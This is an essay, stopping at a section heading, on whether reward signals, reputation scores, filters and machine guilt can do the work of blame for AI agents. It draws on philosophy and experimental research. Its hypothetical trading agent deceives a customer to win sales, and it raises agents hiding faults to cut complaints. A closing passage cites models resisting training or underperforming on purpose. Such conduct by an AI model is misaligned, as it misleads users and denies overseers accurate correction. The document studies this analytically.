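# Can computational control mechanisms replace social approval and disapproval in artificial agents?

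## What do approval and disapproval do in human groups?

Social control refers to the ways a group keeps its members to shared rules. Some are official, such as courts, fines and prisons. Most are informal, such as thanking people, complaining, gossiping, sulking, or no longer inviting someone. Sociologists have used the term since the 1890s, and philosophers have argued for far longer about what entitles anyone to blame someone else. People now also hand work to artificial agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions with little supervision. An agent can break a rule, but it is unclear whether anyone can shame it. Engineers can use other controls, including learning signals, reputation scores, fines, removal from a system, and rules that make an act impossible. Whether any of these can replace praise and blame depends on what praise and blame do in human groups.

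### Norms, sanctions, praise and blame

Suppose Karim promises to help his friend Joan move flat on Saturday. Instead, he stays in bed, and Joan and her sister carry the boxes down four flights of stairs.

Karim has broken a norm, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. According to the psychologists Voiklis and Malle in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, norms differ from mere goals and habits because people take into account that enough members of the community follow them and that enough expect and demand that others do too. People demand that Karim keep his promises, but nobody demands that he sleep late on Saturdays, though he may have a habit of doing so.

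A sanction is a response to conduct that expresses approval or disapproval, or attaches a benefit or disadvantage to it. If Karim had come, Joan's thanks and the pizza afterwards would have been positive sanctions. Her reproach on Sunday and her refusal to lend him her car are negative ones. All of these are informal, since Joan applies them on her own account. A court that fines a removal firm for taking a deposit and never turning up imposes a formal sanction, under an institution's rules. Voiklis and Malle conclude from the evidence in anthropology, psychology and legal studies that informal regulation is older than formal regulation, appears early in childhood, and is still the main way of keeping individuals in line with collective interests. Scholars had long believed that the state and the law did most of the regulating.

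The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgement that a person is morally responsible for something wrong or bad. Praise is the counterpart for something right or good. A minor wrong is enough for blame, but minimally decent behaviour hardly earns praise. If Karim had merely turned up at the agreed hour, Joan would have thanked him but hardly praised him. Blame also tends to make a person liable to penalties, which is one reason philosophers write far more about it. Accountability means being open to demands, blame and penalties from others for what one has done. Karim is accountable to Joan for Saturday in a way that her neighbour, who also stayed in bed, is not.

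### From the breach to the lesson

A sanction depends on a shared rule. If Karim told Joan "I'll try to come" and only she took that as a promise, he will learn little from her anger when he doesn't come, except that she is easily offended.

Next, somebody has to notice the breach and trace it to a person. In Voiklis and Malle's model, an observer notices a bad event, asks whether an agent caused it by violating a norm, and then works out what was going on in that agent's mind. Karim's absence looks the same whether he overslept, was in hospital or never meant to come. Joan needs little more than the rule to judge whether skipping the move was permissible, but to blame him she needs to know how serious the breach was, whether he intended it, what reasons he had, and whether he could have prevented it.

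Joan must then decide whether to say anything. She may hold back because of her role or for fear of retaliation, even when she is sure her criticism is justified. If she does speak, her criticism has to fit the offence. Voiklis and Malle had people rate 28 verbs of moral criticism, ranging from chiding to lashing out. The ratings varied mostly by how intense the criticism was and whether the critic aimed it at the offender or voiced it to others. In further studies, participants disapproved of overblaming, meaning harsh criticism of a mild offence, and were more tolerant of underblaming. So Joan risks her own standing if she screams at Karim for being ten minutes late. Voiklis and Malle think this pressure keeps blame tolerably fair and tied to evidence. The idea is plausible, but they say nobody has tested it directly, and they note that groups often deny the same fairness to outsiders and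 people of lower status.

Karim now has to work out what Joan knows, what she wants, and what she could do about it. He can deny the charge, excuse himself or admit it. The reproach stings because he minds what she thinks of him, and if it works he sets an alarm next time. It may also start to repair their relationship. The British philosopher Strawson (1962) argued in *Freedom and Resentment* that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's conduct showed an attitude others might properly resent, and partly to renounce that attitude for the future. To forgive, on his account, is to accept the renunciation and give up the resentment. If Karim shrugs instead of apologizing, Joan can repeat the criticism, complain about him to their friends, or see less of him.

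The friends learn something too, though none of them has broken a promise. They can tell from Joan's visible anger how much the norm matters to her and what might follow if they did the same, so one awkward conversation on Sunday can change how a dozen people behave. Voiklis and Malle describe conveying this information as one of the main uses of emotion in public criticism, and as a way the young learn which rules matter most.

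### Guilt without an audience

People can only approve or disapprove of behaviour they find out about. Groups still don't have to watch their members constantly, because most people come to hold the rules as their own, a process social scientists call internalisation. A child who shares toys because a parent is in the room will, after enough years of praise and scolding, share them when the parent is gone and feel bad about not sharing.

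Much of this influence comes from guilt, which can move people even when nobody would reproach them. Suppose Joan moves again a year later and Karim could plead a migraine that nobody can check. He has no reproach to fear, but he can foresee how guilty he would feel on the sofa while she carried boxes, and that may be enough to make him go. Voiklis and Malle list this simulation of one's own future guilt among the things people draw on in moral decisions, along with empathy for the possible victim and the thought of what others would do. Expected guilt and fear of reproach lead to different behavior only when nobody would find out, so an observer who only ever sees Karim in company cannot tell which of them moves him.

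Guilt also tends to make people confess, apologise and make amends after they have done wrong, without anyone demanding it. Strawson adds that guilt goes with a readiness to accept punishment as deserved, whereas the same loss inflicted by a stranger would produce only resentment.

### Who pays for the punishing?

If Joan reproaches Karim, she will have an unpleasant afternoon and may lose a friend. If he reforms, most of the benefit goes to other people he makes promises to. Purely self-interested people would therefore each leave the reproaching to someone else, and nobody would do it. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the classic experiment on this problem in 2002.

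Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary of the experiment, describes a public goods game in which each of four players received 20 money units per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenters enlarged the pool and divided it equally among the four, whatever each had given. Suppose each unit in the pool pays every player 0.4 units. A player who gives one unit gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6, while the group gains. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 units. If one keeps all 20 and the others still give everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

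The players went through six rounds of this game without punishment and six rounds with it. When punishment was allowed, a player who had seen what the others gave could pay one unit to take three away from someone else. In the example above, the free rider has gained 12 units by cheating, so the other three need to spend only four units in total to cancel the gain. But whoever spends them gets nothing back. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two players ever met twice, which meant, as the social theorist Elster (2005) stresses, that nobody could punish in order to build a reputation. Selfish players would never pay to punish, and other selfish players would know this and not be deterred.

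In Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment, people paid to punish free riders. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was available and fell when it was not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Consistent with this explanation, *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people in several other public goods experiments also punished free riders at their own expense, even when others could not immediately see it. But Elster notes that many subjects are consistently selfish, and that the rules of the game can lead selfish subjects to imitate cooperative ones or cooperative subjects to imitate selfish ones.

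Punishment does not always increase cooperation. The 2019 review *Punishment* describes studies in which free riders cooperated more after light punishment but not after harsh punishment, or in early rounds but not in later ones. A meta-analysis of 18 societies, cited in the review, found that the option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. It also found signs that journals favour positive results. Most of the studies with a clear positive effect did not let the targets retaliate, whereas Karim could retaliate against Joan. Some players also pay to punish the people who contributed most, which researchers call antisocial punishment, so giving group members the power to punish does not ensure that they will use it to enforce the norm.

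The design also confounds the loss of money with disapproval, since a player who loses three units learns at the same time that somebody disapproves. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high rates of cooperation over many rounds, even without punishment for free riders. Money is evidently not the only motive in these games.

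### Strawson's objection to blame as a tool

Some philosophers have concluded that blame is an instrument for changing conduct and that people are right to use it when it works. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a motive should be applied so that reward and punishment achieve their goal. J. J. C. Smart held in 1961 that calling somebody responsible means only that, given a motive to act otherwise, the person would have done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an awkward consequence of this view. If only results count, it may sometimes be right to treat someone as blameworthy even though everyone in charge knows that person is innocent. For example, Joan's friends might all become more reliable after a furious scene about a promise that nobody broke.

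Strawson's lecture is the best-known reply. He was addressing the dispute over determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything people do. "Optimists" held that blame would still be justified if determinism were true, because it would still be useful. "Pessimists" held that real guilt requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought both had lost sight of the ordinary fact that people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes you resent him.

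Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for the feelings people have in response to others' attitudes towards them, most plainly resentment and gratitude. These feelings rest on a demand that other people show us some degree of goodwill, and they take a different form for each position in a quarrel. Joan resents what Karim did, her sister is indignant on her behalf, and Karim feels guilty. Strawson doubted that anyone recognisably human could have one of these three forms fully developed without a trace of the others.

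If Karim was in hospital, Joan stops resenting him but still expects regard from him. If he is four years old or deluded, she wholly or partly gives up that expectation. She then takes what Strawson called the objective attitude, and sees Karim as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson wrote of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". Parents of small children move gradually between the objective attitude and the expectation of regard, and anyone can take the objective attitude towards a normal adult for a while, to escape the strains of involvement or to settle a policy.

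Strawson objects that the optimist describes blame entirely in terms that fit only the objective attitude, counting the effects of the practice but leaving out the attitudes people express in it. He called this a "one-eyed utilitarianism". If Joan tells Karim off purely to make him more dependable, she is managing him, and if he realises this, he has a grievance of his own.

Strawson leaves room for the effects to matter. Near the end of the lecture he grants that the optimist's view, radically modified, is the right one, and that people may have good reason to drop a practice that turns out not to work. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* therefore takes him to have found a gap in the optimist's account rather than a refutation of it. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads him as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their results. The text supports the milder reading, which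 also fits Karim's case better. He changes partly because he takes Joan's resentment to be real, and it may stop working if he suspects it is a technique.

A harder objection is that if being responsible is nothing more than being someone whom a community's members resent and praise, then the community's practices seem immune to criticism, however cruel. Strawson allowed for criticism and reform within the general framework of these attitudes, but held that the framework as a whole neither has nor needs an outside justification. Later philosophers have tried to supply a firmer standard. R. Jay Wallace, for example, appeals to fairness, which he thinks people are already committed to when they hold one another responsible.

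### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers after Strawson also noticed that "Karim is responsible" can mean several things. Conduct is attributable to a person when it shows something morally significant about their character or values, as the lie-in may show that Karim is careless of his friends. A person is answerable for conduct when others can ask for their reasons, as Joan does when she asks Karim what he was thinking. A person is accountable when others may also make demands, blame and penalise, as Joan does when she reproaches him and keeps her car.

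Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that these are three distinct kinds of responsibility. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. An agent may then be responsible in one sense but not another, and open to some responses but not others. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title as Shoemaker's paper, accepts only answerability. She points out that she is not responsible for her height because nobody can sensibly ask her to justify it. In her view, accountability is answerability when someone has violated an obligation to others, and attributability alone is not responsibility. If Smith is right, an agent whose conduct reflects no judgement about reasons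 is not a proper target of blame, however well it responds to penalties.

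## What would an equivalent for machines have to do?

An engineer who wants a machine to stop misleading people can ask whether some other arrangement would have the same effects on the machine, and on everyone else, that blame has among people. Sociologists call such an arrangement a functional equivalent, meaning something different in kind that has the same effects within the system where it works. The engineer may look for one without caring whether the machine is a proper target of blame.

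The idea comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who set it out in the 1940s. Many anthropologists of the time thought each of a society's customs was indispensable, like an organ in a body. Merton replied that a society may need certain things done without needing any particular custom to do them. Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, quotes what Merton called a major theorem: just as one item may have several functions, "so may the same function be diversely fulfilled by alternative items".

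One custom can serve several functions, so a substitute may serve only some of them. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) retells Merton's example of the Hopi ceremonies for rain, which cannot produce rain but do strengthen ties between relatives. An irrigation canal would water the maize, but the relatives might stop meeting. Similarly, Elwell notes that the French sociologist Durkheim thought criminal punishment affected everyone else as well as the criminals, because it makes the rules explicit and builds agreement about them. A device that silently reformed every offender would not have this effect on everyone else.

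Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa also distinguish two meanings of "function". A thing's proper function explains why it exists, through some history of selection. Its role function is what it contributes to a particular system now. If somebody uses a knife to tighten screws, that is its role function, though nobody made it for that purpose. A substitute for blame has to match blame's role functions, whatever its own history. Since a role function depends on the system, any claim that the substitute has "the same function" needs to specify which system is meant. A reputation score may serve the function of disapproval in a marketplace, where it steers customers, without changing anything inside the machine.

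Merton also insisted on distinguishing functions from motives. Joan reproaches Karim because he has hurt her, not to make him buy an alarm clock, but he buys one as a result. An equivalent could have that effect without the motive. Listing the effects can't settle whether something morally important would be lost along with the motive.

### Replacing the response, the sensitivity or the practice

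Suppose a brokerage runs an agent that trades for customers and answers their questions. Ruth, who has just retired, asks whether she could take her money out of a certain fund at any time. The agent has access to the fund's terms, which lock the money in for five years, but its training has favoured answers that lead to sales, and it tells her she could. She invests £40,000. In March her roof leaks, and she learns that she can't withdraw the money to repair it.

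If a human broker had done this, Ruth would have reproached him. His colleagues might have stopped having lunch with him, and he might have felt ashamed enough to tell the next customer about the lock-in. People who propose a technical equivalent may want to replace the reproach, the shame, or the whole practice of reproaching people and making them ashamed. People often confuse these three proposals.

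A reputation score replaces the response. Ruth gives the agent one star, and its average falls from 4.8 to 4.7. Unlike a frown, the score reaches thousands of strangers. But a frown changes a broker's conduct because he minds it, while the agent's conduct will change only if something connects the score to its choices. For example, it might be instructed to protect its rating, or the brokerage might send customers elsewhere until the developers fix it. Otherwise, the score warns the customers who read it, but the agent keeps giving everyone else the same answer. One star is also much less informative than a reproach, since Ruth could just as well have given it for slow replies.

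A learning signal replaces the sensitivity to disapproval, so the agent doesn't need to mind being criticized. The disapproval can still come from people, as when Ruth's furious message goes into the training data and training makes answers like the one she received less likely. What the agent learns depends on what the signal tracks. If it tracks complaints, the agent can reduce them by telling the truth about lock-ins, or by misleading only those customers who won't need their money for years. An honest broker would be ashamed even of a lie that nobody discovered. This is one reason to want machine guilt, an internal state that would register a wrong even if nobody complained.

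A filter replaces the practice with software that checks every statement about withdrawals against the fund's documents and blocks the false ones before Ruth can read them. This kind of prevention makes the act impossible, so the agent's response to penalties does not matter. Deterrence makes an act less frequent by making its expected penalty exceed its expected gain. If a misleading sale earns £400 and the brokerage catches one in ten, the total penalty for each one it catches has to exceed £4,000, and the agent has to have something to lose. But a filter only blocks acts that somebody has described in advance. The agent could truthfully write that most customers never need to withdraw early, and Ruth would be no better informed. A new filter would not help her with the roof either, because she still could not get at her money.

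Scores, learning signals and filters are all control mechanisms, meaning built devices that keep an agent's conduct within set limits, whether or not they work by sanctions. A filter does not work by sanctions. Like a locked door, it blocks an action without expressing disapproval. Proving that filters keep trading agents more honest than shame kept brokers would therefore not show that anything in the agents does what shame does.

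### Which functions of blame survive with a machine?

To judge a substitute for blame, we need a list of what blame does. Altehenger and Menges (2024) provide one in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, though they ask whether people should blame AI systems as they blame one another, not what could replace blame.

Altehenger and Menges use "blame" broadly, to cover open anger, unvoiced resentment, and calmly unfriending someone online. They consider blame directed at agents in a minimal sense borrowed from the philosopher Christian List. Such an agent has states that represent how things are, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. They assume that many existing AI systems qualify. Toddlers and many animals also qualify, and it is an open question whether it makes sense to blame them.

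Altehenger and Menges's argument has two premises. The first is that blaming has several valuable functions, by which they mean good effects. The second is that if enough of these functions would survive with a new kind of target, people have a pro tanto reason to extend blame to it, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. "Enough" means enough for blame still to have a point. They don't say how many functions that takes or whether some count for more than others. This matters a good deal because some functions would survive much better than others.

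Altehenger and Menges begin by setting aside retribution, the idea that blame helps give the guilty what they deserve. They doubt that this function is valuable, because they see nothing good in harming a guilty party for its own sake. They also doubt that blame can harm a machine, since it would have to cause painful experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or make a life go worse. They argue that AI systems plausibly have no conscious experience, and that it is far from clear what their interests or quality of life would be. The systems may have desires, but they see little reason to expect that blame would generally frustrate them, as it does with nearly all people. This last point is the weakest, because whether blame can frustrate a machine's desires depends on what its developers trained it to pursue. If the brokerage has trained its agent to keep its rating high, Ruth's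 one star does frustrate a goal, in the minimal sense of "goal" that Altehenger and Menges use. They claim only that retribution probably fails for current and near-future systems.

Blame could still change the target's behaviour when the target is a machine, at least in principle. A supervisor could read the complaints and alter the system's priorities, or the system could learn from a large collection of blaming responses and continue to learn from new ones. Altehenger and Menges think machines may even be easier to correct than people, since a machine would not relapse through weakness of will and could be programmed not to shift the blame to someone else. That is too hopeful, because an agent could also change its behaviour by hiding the lock-in more skilfully, which would reduce complaints without correcting the fault.

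Blame can also start a conversation about whether something was wrong, as when Joan reproaches Karim and he explains himself or apologises. Altehenger and Menges, who finished their paper in 2023, thought that AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, could not take part in such a conversation because they could not explain their decisions. A current language model can generate reasons and an apology for Ruth, but the doubt still applies because those reasons may not be what produced the original answer. More originally, they argue that the conversation does not need the wrongdoer. People still discuss what American slaveholders did, and become better judges of right and wrong by doing so, though no slaveholder can reply. Similarly, pedestrians can argue with each other about a self-driving car that prioritises a quick journey over their safety.

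People can still protest against a machine, for a similar reason. Protesting means putting on record that a certain treatment was unacceptable, and people can do that against a dictator who will never hear of it. The pedestrians can likewise stand up for their safety whether or not the car registers their protest.

Blame also signals the blamer's values. Someone who snaps at a colleague for a racist joke shows the victim and the bystanders which norms she holds. Such reactions are reliable evidence of her norms because they are nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. She could show the same norms by objecting to a robot waiter that served white customers first. Altehenger and Menges expect this function of blame to matter more as machines take over jobs that people also do.

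The last function is managing relationships. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, to blame someone is roughly to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and to adjust one's attitudes to them. For example, an employer whose butler draws up careless staff plans gives the task to somebody else, and the public stops trusting a ferry company after an accident. Similarly, if a household used an AI system for the staff plans and it began to neglect them in favour of hunting for bargains online, the household would stop relying on it and replace it. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame. They distinguish it from ceasing to rely on a leaking kettle, which makes no decisions and so cannot fall short of a standard for making them. They are probably right, though this is a rather thin kind of blame.

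Of the functions that survive, only changing the target's behaviour depends on the machine's response. Protest, signalling and the conversation about the machine survive easily because they work among the people who are watching. The paper therefore gives people a good reason to keep objecting when machines do harm, but much weaker support for the idea that their objections will stop the machines from doing harm. The pedestrians could stand up for their safety just as well by blaming the company that built the car.

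### Blaming what is not blameworthy

None of this makes the car blameworthy. Whether it makes sense to blame the car depends on the point of blaming it, while whether the car is blameworthy depends on whether it is morally responsible for what it did. Altehenger and Menges hold that either could be true without the other. For example, parents may be right to scold a small child who is not fully responsible if the scolding does some good, and an adult may deserve a reproach that will achieve nothing.

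For blame to be fully appropriate, in their view, it must also be fitting and deserved, so the target must be blameworthy. List sees no barrier in principle to a future AI system meeting the conditions. Altehenger and Menges leave the question open and argue that it may be less pressing than it looks. The usual objection to blaming those who don't deserve it is that blame hurts them unfairly, which doesn't apply if blame cannot hurt a machine. This would also weaken the old objection that using blame as a tool could justify raging at someone over a promise nobody broke, because the innocent target would not suffer. But this reply holds only if the machine cannot be harmed, so developers would bring the objection back if they gave a machine something like suffering to make blame work on it as it works on people.

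Blaming a machine can still harm other people. If Ruth directs all her anger at the agent, the managers who had it trained to sell may escape blame. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is a real drawback. They answer that they only claimed a pro tanto reason to blame machines, which other reasons can outweigh, and that in some cases no human being will be blameworthy anyway. They add that a victim may need support immediately, when the real culprit is not there.

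### The retribution gap

Altehenger and Menges can drop retribution from the inventory because they see no value in it, but many other people do. The philosopher Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this will cause trouble as robots come to act with less human control. When an agent causes harm, people look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm, so people will look for culprits among the robots and the companies that make them. Often neither will deserve punishment, so people will want retribution without having a proper target for it. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

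Danaher supports the claim about human nature with three kinds of evidence. People readily see an agent behind events, even where there is none. They punish those who break group norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off. And when they punish, they care more about how serious the act was and how culpable the offender was than about whether the penalty will deter anyone. He doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that culpability requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless, since a learning system can do things nobody expected, and any remaining blame will be spread thinly over a large team. He does not say that makers are never to blame. Ruth's brokerage, for example, has a poor excuse, because anyone who rewards a machine for sales can foresee that some sales will be dishonest.

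Compensation is a separate and much easier problem. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault (strict liability), or victims can draw on an insurance fund. Ruth might get her £40,000 back in this way, even though nobody deserved to pay it.

A strict retributivist could deny that there is any gap. On that view, punishment is right only when somebody deserves it, and in Danaher's cases nobody who deserves it goes free. Danaher grants this. He means a gap between the punishment people want and what retributive theory allows, and he thinks it matters because people may satisfy that desire in bad ways.

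They might, for instance, punish the machine. In the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotelier Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch and seems to feel better afterwards. Danaher replies that people who treated robots like this would be fooling themselves, and that companies would have a motive to build robots that draw blame away from the company. Another proposal is to hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as commanders are for their troops. Danaher thinks this might close the gap, but he recalls the Japanese general Yamashita, who was executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed, allegedly without his knowledge. Many people thought that unjust. An equally strict rule for managers could punish people who did nothing wrong, and might slow the development of robots that would save lives.

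If the gap stays open, Danaher expects scapegoating, and perhaps a loss of trust in courts that cannot find anyone to punish. He also sees an opportunity for people who want punishment to be less retributive, since the public would have to get used to harm without culprits. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, point out that scapegoating covers two dangers. People may mistakenly condemn a careful programmer or excuse a careless one, or a company may deliberately steer blame away from itself. In their experiment, 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a military aircraft bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI system.

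### Do people want to punish machines?

Judging an act wrong is different from wanting to punish whoever did it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked about punishment directly. They recruited 3,315 US residents online, who each read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human being, acting either alone or under supervision. Participants then rated how responsible the agent was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it was doing, on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

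Participants' average wish to punish was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Their ratings of responsibility showed a similar gap, at 1.48 and 2.34. They thought the machines were barely aware of their actions, with an average awareness rating of 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans. Whether the machine was a robot or a program without a body made almost no difference.

Before reading the story, the participants who would judge a machine rated what punishing one could achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), but they thought machines could learn from their wrongs (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine, and giving them physical independence (−0.55). Lima and colleagues report that most participants still wanted to punish the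 machine, and they found the same pattern in a representative sample of 244 people.

Participants were divided over punishment, so it is misleading to read the average of 1.42 as mild public support. The standard deviation was 1.28, whereas an even spread over the four answers would have given about 1.1, so opinion must have gathered towards the two ends. Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number wanted no punishment at all. The contradiction is also milder in individuals than in the averages. Those who expected punishment to deter the machine wanted more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who expected it to serve as retribution (0.28). Belief in reform had no correlation with the wish to punish (−0.02), which counts against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that the hope of reforming the machine may drive that wish.

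People have even paid to punish a computer. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the subject, describes an experiment in which a program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less, much as the players in Fehr and Gächter's game did to one another. Afterwards they recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Anger may explain part of the difference from Lima's results, since these participants had just lost out, whereas Lima's were answering a questionnaire.

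Ungless and colleagues distinguish punishment as conditioning, in which a system loses points or power and learns from it, from punishment in the usual sense, which also involves warning others and giving offenders what they deserve. They expect that conditioning alone will not satisfy the public, and that punishing the developer instead may not either, because victims cannot choose what will satisfy them. They call this possible shortfall a "satisfaction gap". The gap is still a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how large it is or tested which penalties would close it. Even deleting the machine might not satisfy people, because they may not see deletion as harming it.

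People's judgements of a machine also depend on what they believe about its mind. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 US participants about "Jarvis", who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Participants' judgements of how wrong the act was depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew, and hardly at all on which of the three Jarvis was. According to Ungless and colleagues, participants who agreed that the robot knew meant it literally. So the low awareness ratings in Lima's survey may not carry over to a case like Ruth's, where the agent had the fund's terms available when it gave the false answer.

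Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether blaming machines reduces the blame placed on people. In one, from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user told an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking into bank accounts. The fifty participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The user had asked for nothing illegal, so this difference is not obviously unfair. But the story included only the AI and the user, and participants might have put some of the blame on a developer if there had been one.

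In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 US participants the legal tests for fault, such as whether a party took reasonable care, and had them act as jurors in cases like a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than the company. The range is too wide to show how common this is, but the finding complicates the worry that blaming a machine shields the company behind it, because forbidding people to blame the machine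 may not protect the victim.

### Requirements for a mechanism

A mechanism that is to take over from praise and blame has to work on the machine and also do something for the people around it. No single device need do everything, since several can share the work. Some philosophers would add that the agent must grasp blame as a moral demand, but that is a condition on what the agent is, and effects alone cannot show that it has been met. As far as effects go, these are reasonable things to ask:

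- The mechanism responds to breaches of the norm, and not just to complaints, low ratings or whatever else tends to go with them.
- It treats a serious breach differently from a trivial one, and an accident differently from a deliberate or careless act.
- It reaches whatever determines what the agent does next, whether that is the agent's own learning or the people who run it.
- The improvement lasts when nobody is checking, and extends to misconduct that nobody described in advance.
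- Somebody has a reason to bear the cost of applying it, and cannot easily turn it against those who kept the rule.
- Other agents, and other people, can learn from it what the rule is.
- The victim gets an explanation and some repair, and the people behind the machine cannot use it to escape their own share of the blame.

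## Can learning signals and machine guilt do the work of blame and remorse?

Blame changes what people do only if something in them responds to it. Engineers have two main ideas for building such a response into a machine. One is to train it with rewards and penalties, as developers already do with most language models. The other is to give it machine guilt, so that it registers when it has done wrong.

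### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely. In a neural network, it adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output.

Suppose customers keep asking the brokerage's agent whether they can withdraw from the locked fund, and it says yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time. Yes leads to a sale, which earns a reward of 1, and no earns 0, so the average reward is 0.7. The network computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. A standard update changes each answer's score by

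step size × probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

With a step size of 1, the score for yes rises by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the score for no falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The agent now gives the false answer 78% of the time. If the developers had rewarded the true answer, the same step would have lowered that figure to about 61%. Real models write their answers in small pieces, and the algorithm shifts the probability of each piece by the same principle.

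The algorithm can only strengthen or weaken what the model does in training. Joan can tell Karim to do something he has never tried, such as asking his sister to wake him, but a reward can't introduce a new answer, because the model has to give an answer before it can be rewarded. Penalties have the same limit. If the agent misleads people in a particular way only once in a million conversations, that behaviour will probably never be penalised in training.

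Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to Ruth, so developers use human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters would choose. In the usual version, if one answer scores a point higher than the other, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model therefore learns from a prediction of what raters like, and raters who don't have the fund's terms in front of them may well prefer a confident yes to a disappointing no.

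### How a reward differs from a reproach

The word "reward" is a little misleading, because a model whose answer earns a reward of 1 need not get anything it wants. The training algorithm uses the number to determine which way to move the model's weights. In this respect, training a model is more like breeding dogs for obedience than giving an obedient dog a biscuit. Training may lead a model to pursue high scores, but it doesn't presuppose that the model already does. So a reward is at best an odd kind of sanction. It may begin with a rater's disapproval, but the model receives neither an expression of that disapproval nor anything obviously bad for it.

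A reproach also leaves a memory. Karim can recall what Joan said and which Saturday she meant. After training, a model usually has no record of Ruth's complaint, only slightly different weights. The great advantage of training is that it changes every copy of the model at once, whereas scolding one broker does little to change the others. Developers can instead write the criticism into a file of notes that the agent reads before each conversation. A note changes only the agents that read it, and somebody can delete it, but people can check what it says.

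The two methods also differ in speed. Most companies keep a model's weights fixed while customers are using it. If Ruth complains in March, a note could change the agent's answer that afternoon, but without one the agent may keep giving the same answer until the developers release a new version. Delay also makes a reward harder to learn from. Joan can reproach Karim a month late because she can tell him what she is angry about. A late reward comes without an explanation, so the algorithm must determine which of many earlier actions led to it, a difficulty researchers call the credit-assignment problem.

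A number also conveys no reasons. In *Blame, What is it Good For?*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs imagines a delivery robot called Postie that asks an employee, Bob, to deliver a package, which never arrives. How Postie should respond depends on the reason. If Bob stole the package, Postie should report him and stop trusting him. If he forgot it, Postie should avoid giving him anything urgent. If he lacked access to the building, he is still a good courier for other buildings. Briggs objects that computational models of blame typically output only a degree of blame, which is too little for Postie to decide what to ask of Bob next. A model that receives a low reward similarly gets a score without the reasons for it. The article *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". A low reward can convey the first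 at most, since it doesn't appeal to any rule.

Developers can supply reasons in other ways, such as by training a model on written criticism or giving it a list of principles, but the model still has no chance to reply before the update. If Karim was in hospital, he can say so, and Joan will take back what she said. The algorithm, by contrast, changes the weights whether or not the rating was fair. Even if the agent correctly told Ruth that the brokerage had given it an outdated document, this would not affect its training unless a developer read the conversation and corrected the rating.

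A model may be able to resist training without contesting it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) mentions that it might do this by guarding its present goals against change or by deliberately underperforming. People do something similar when they pretend to accept a reproach they think unfair and then carry on as before. The person who made the reproach then can't find out whether it was unfair.

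### Agents that learn from one another's penalties

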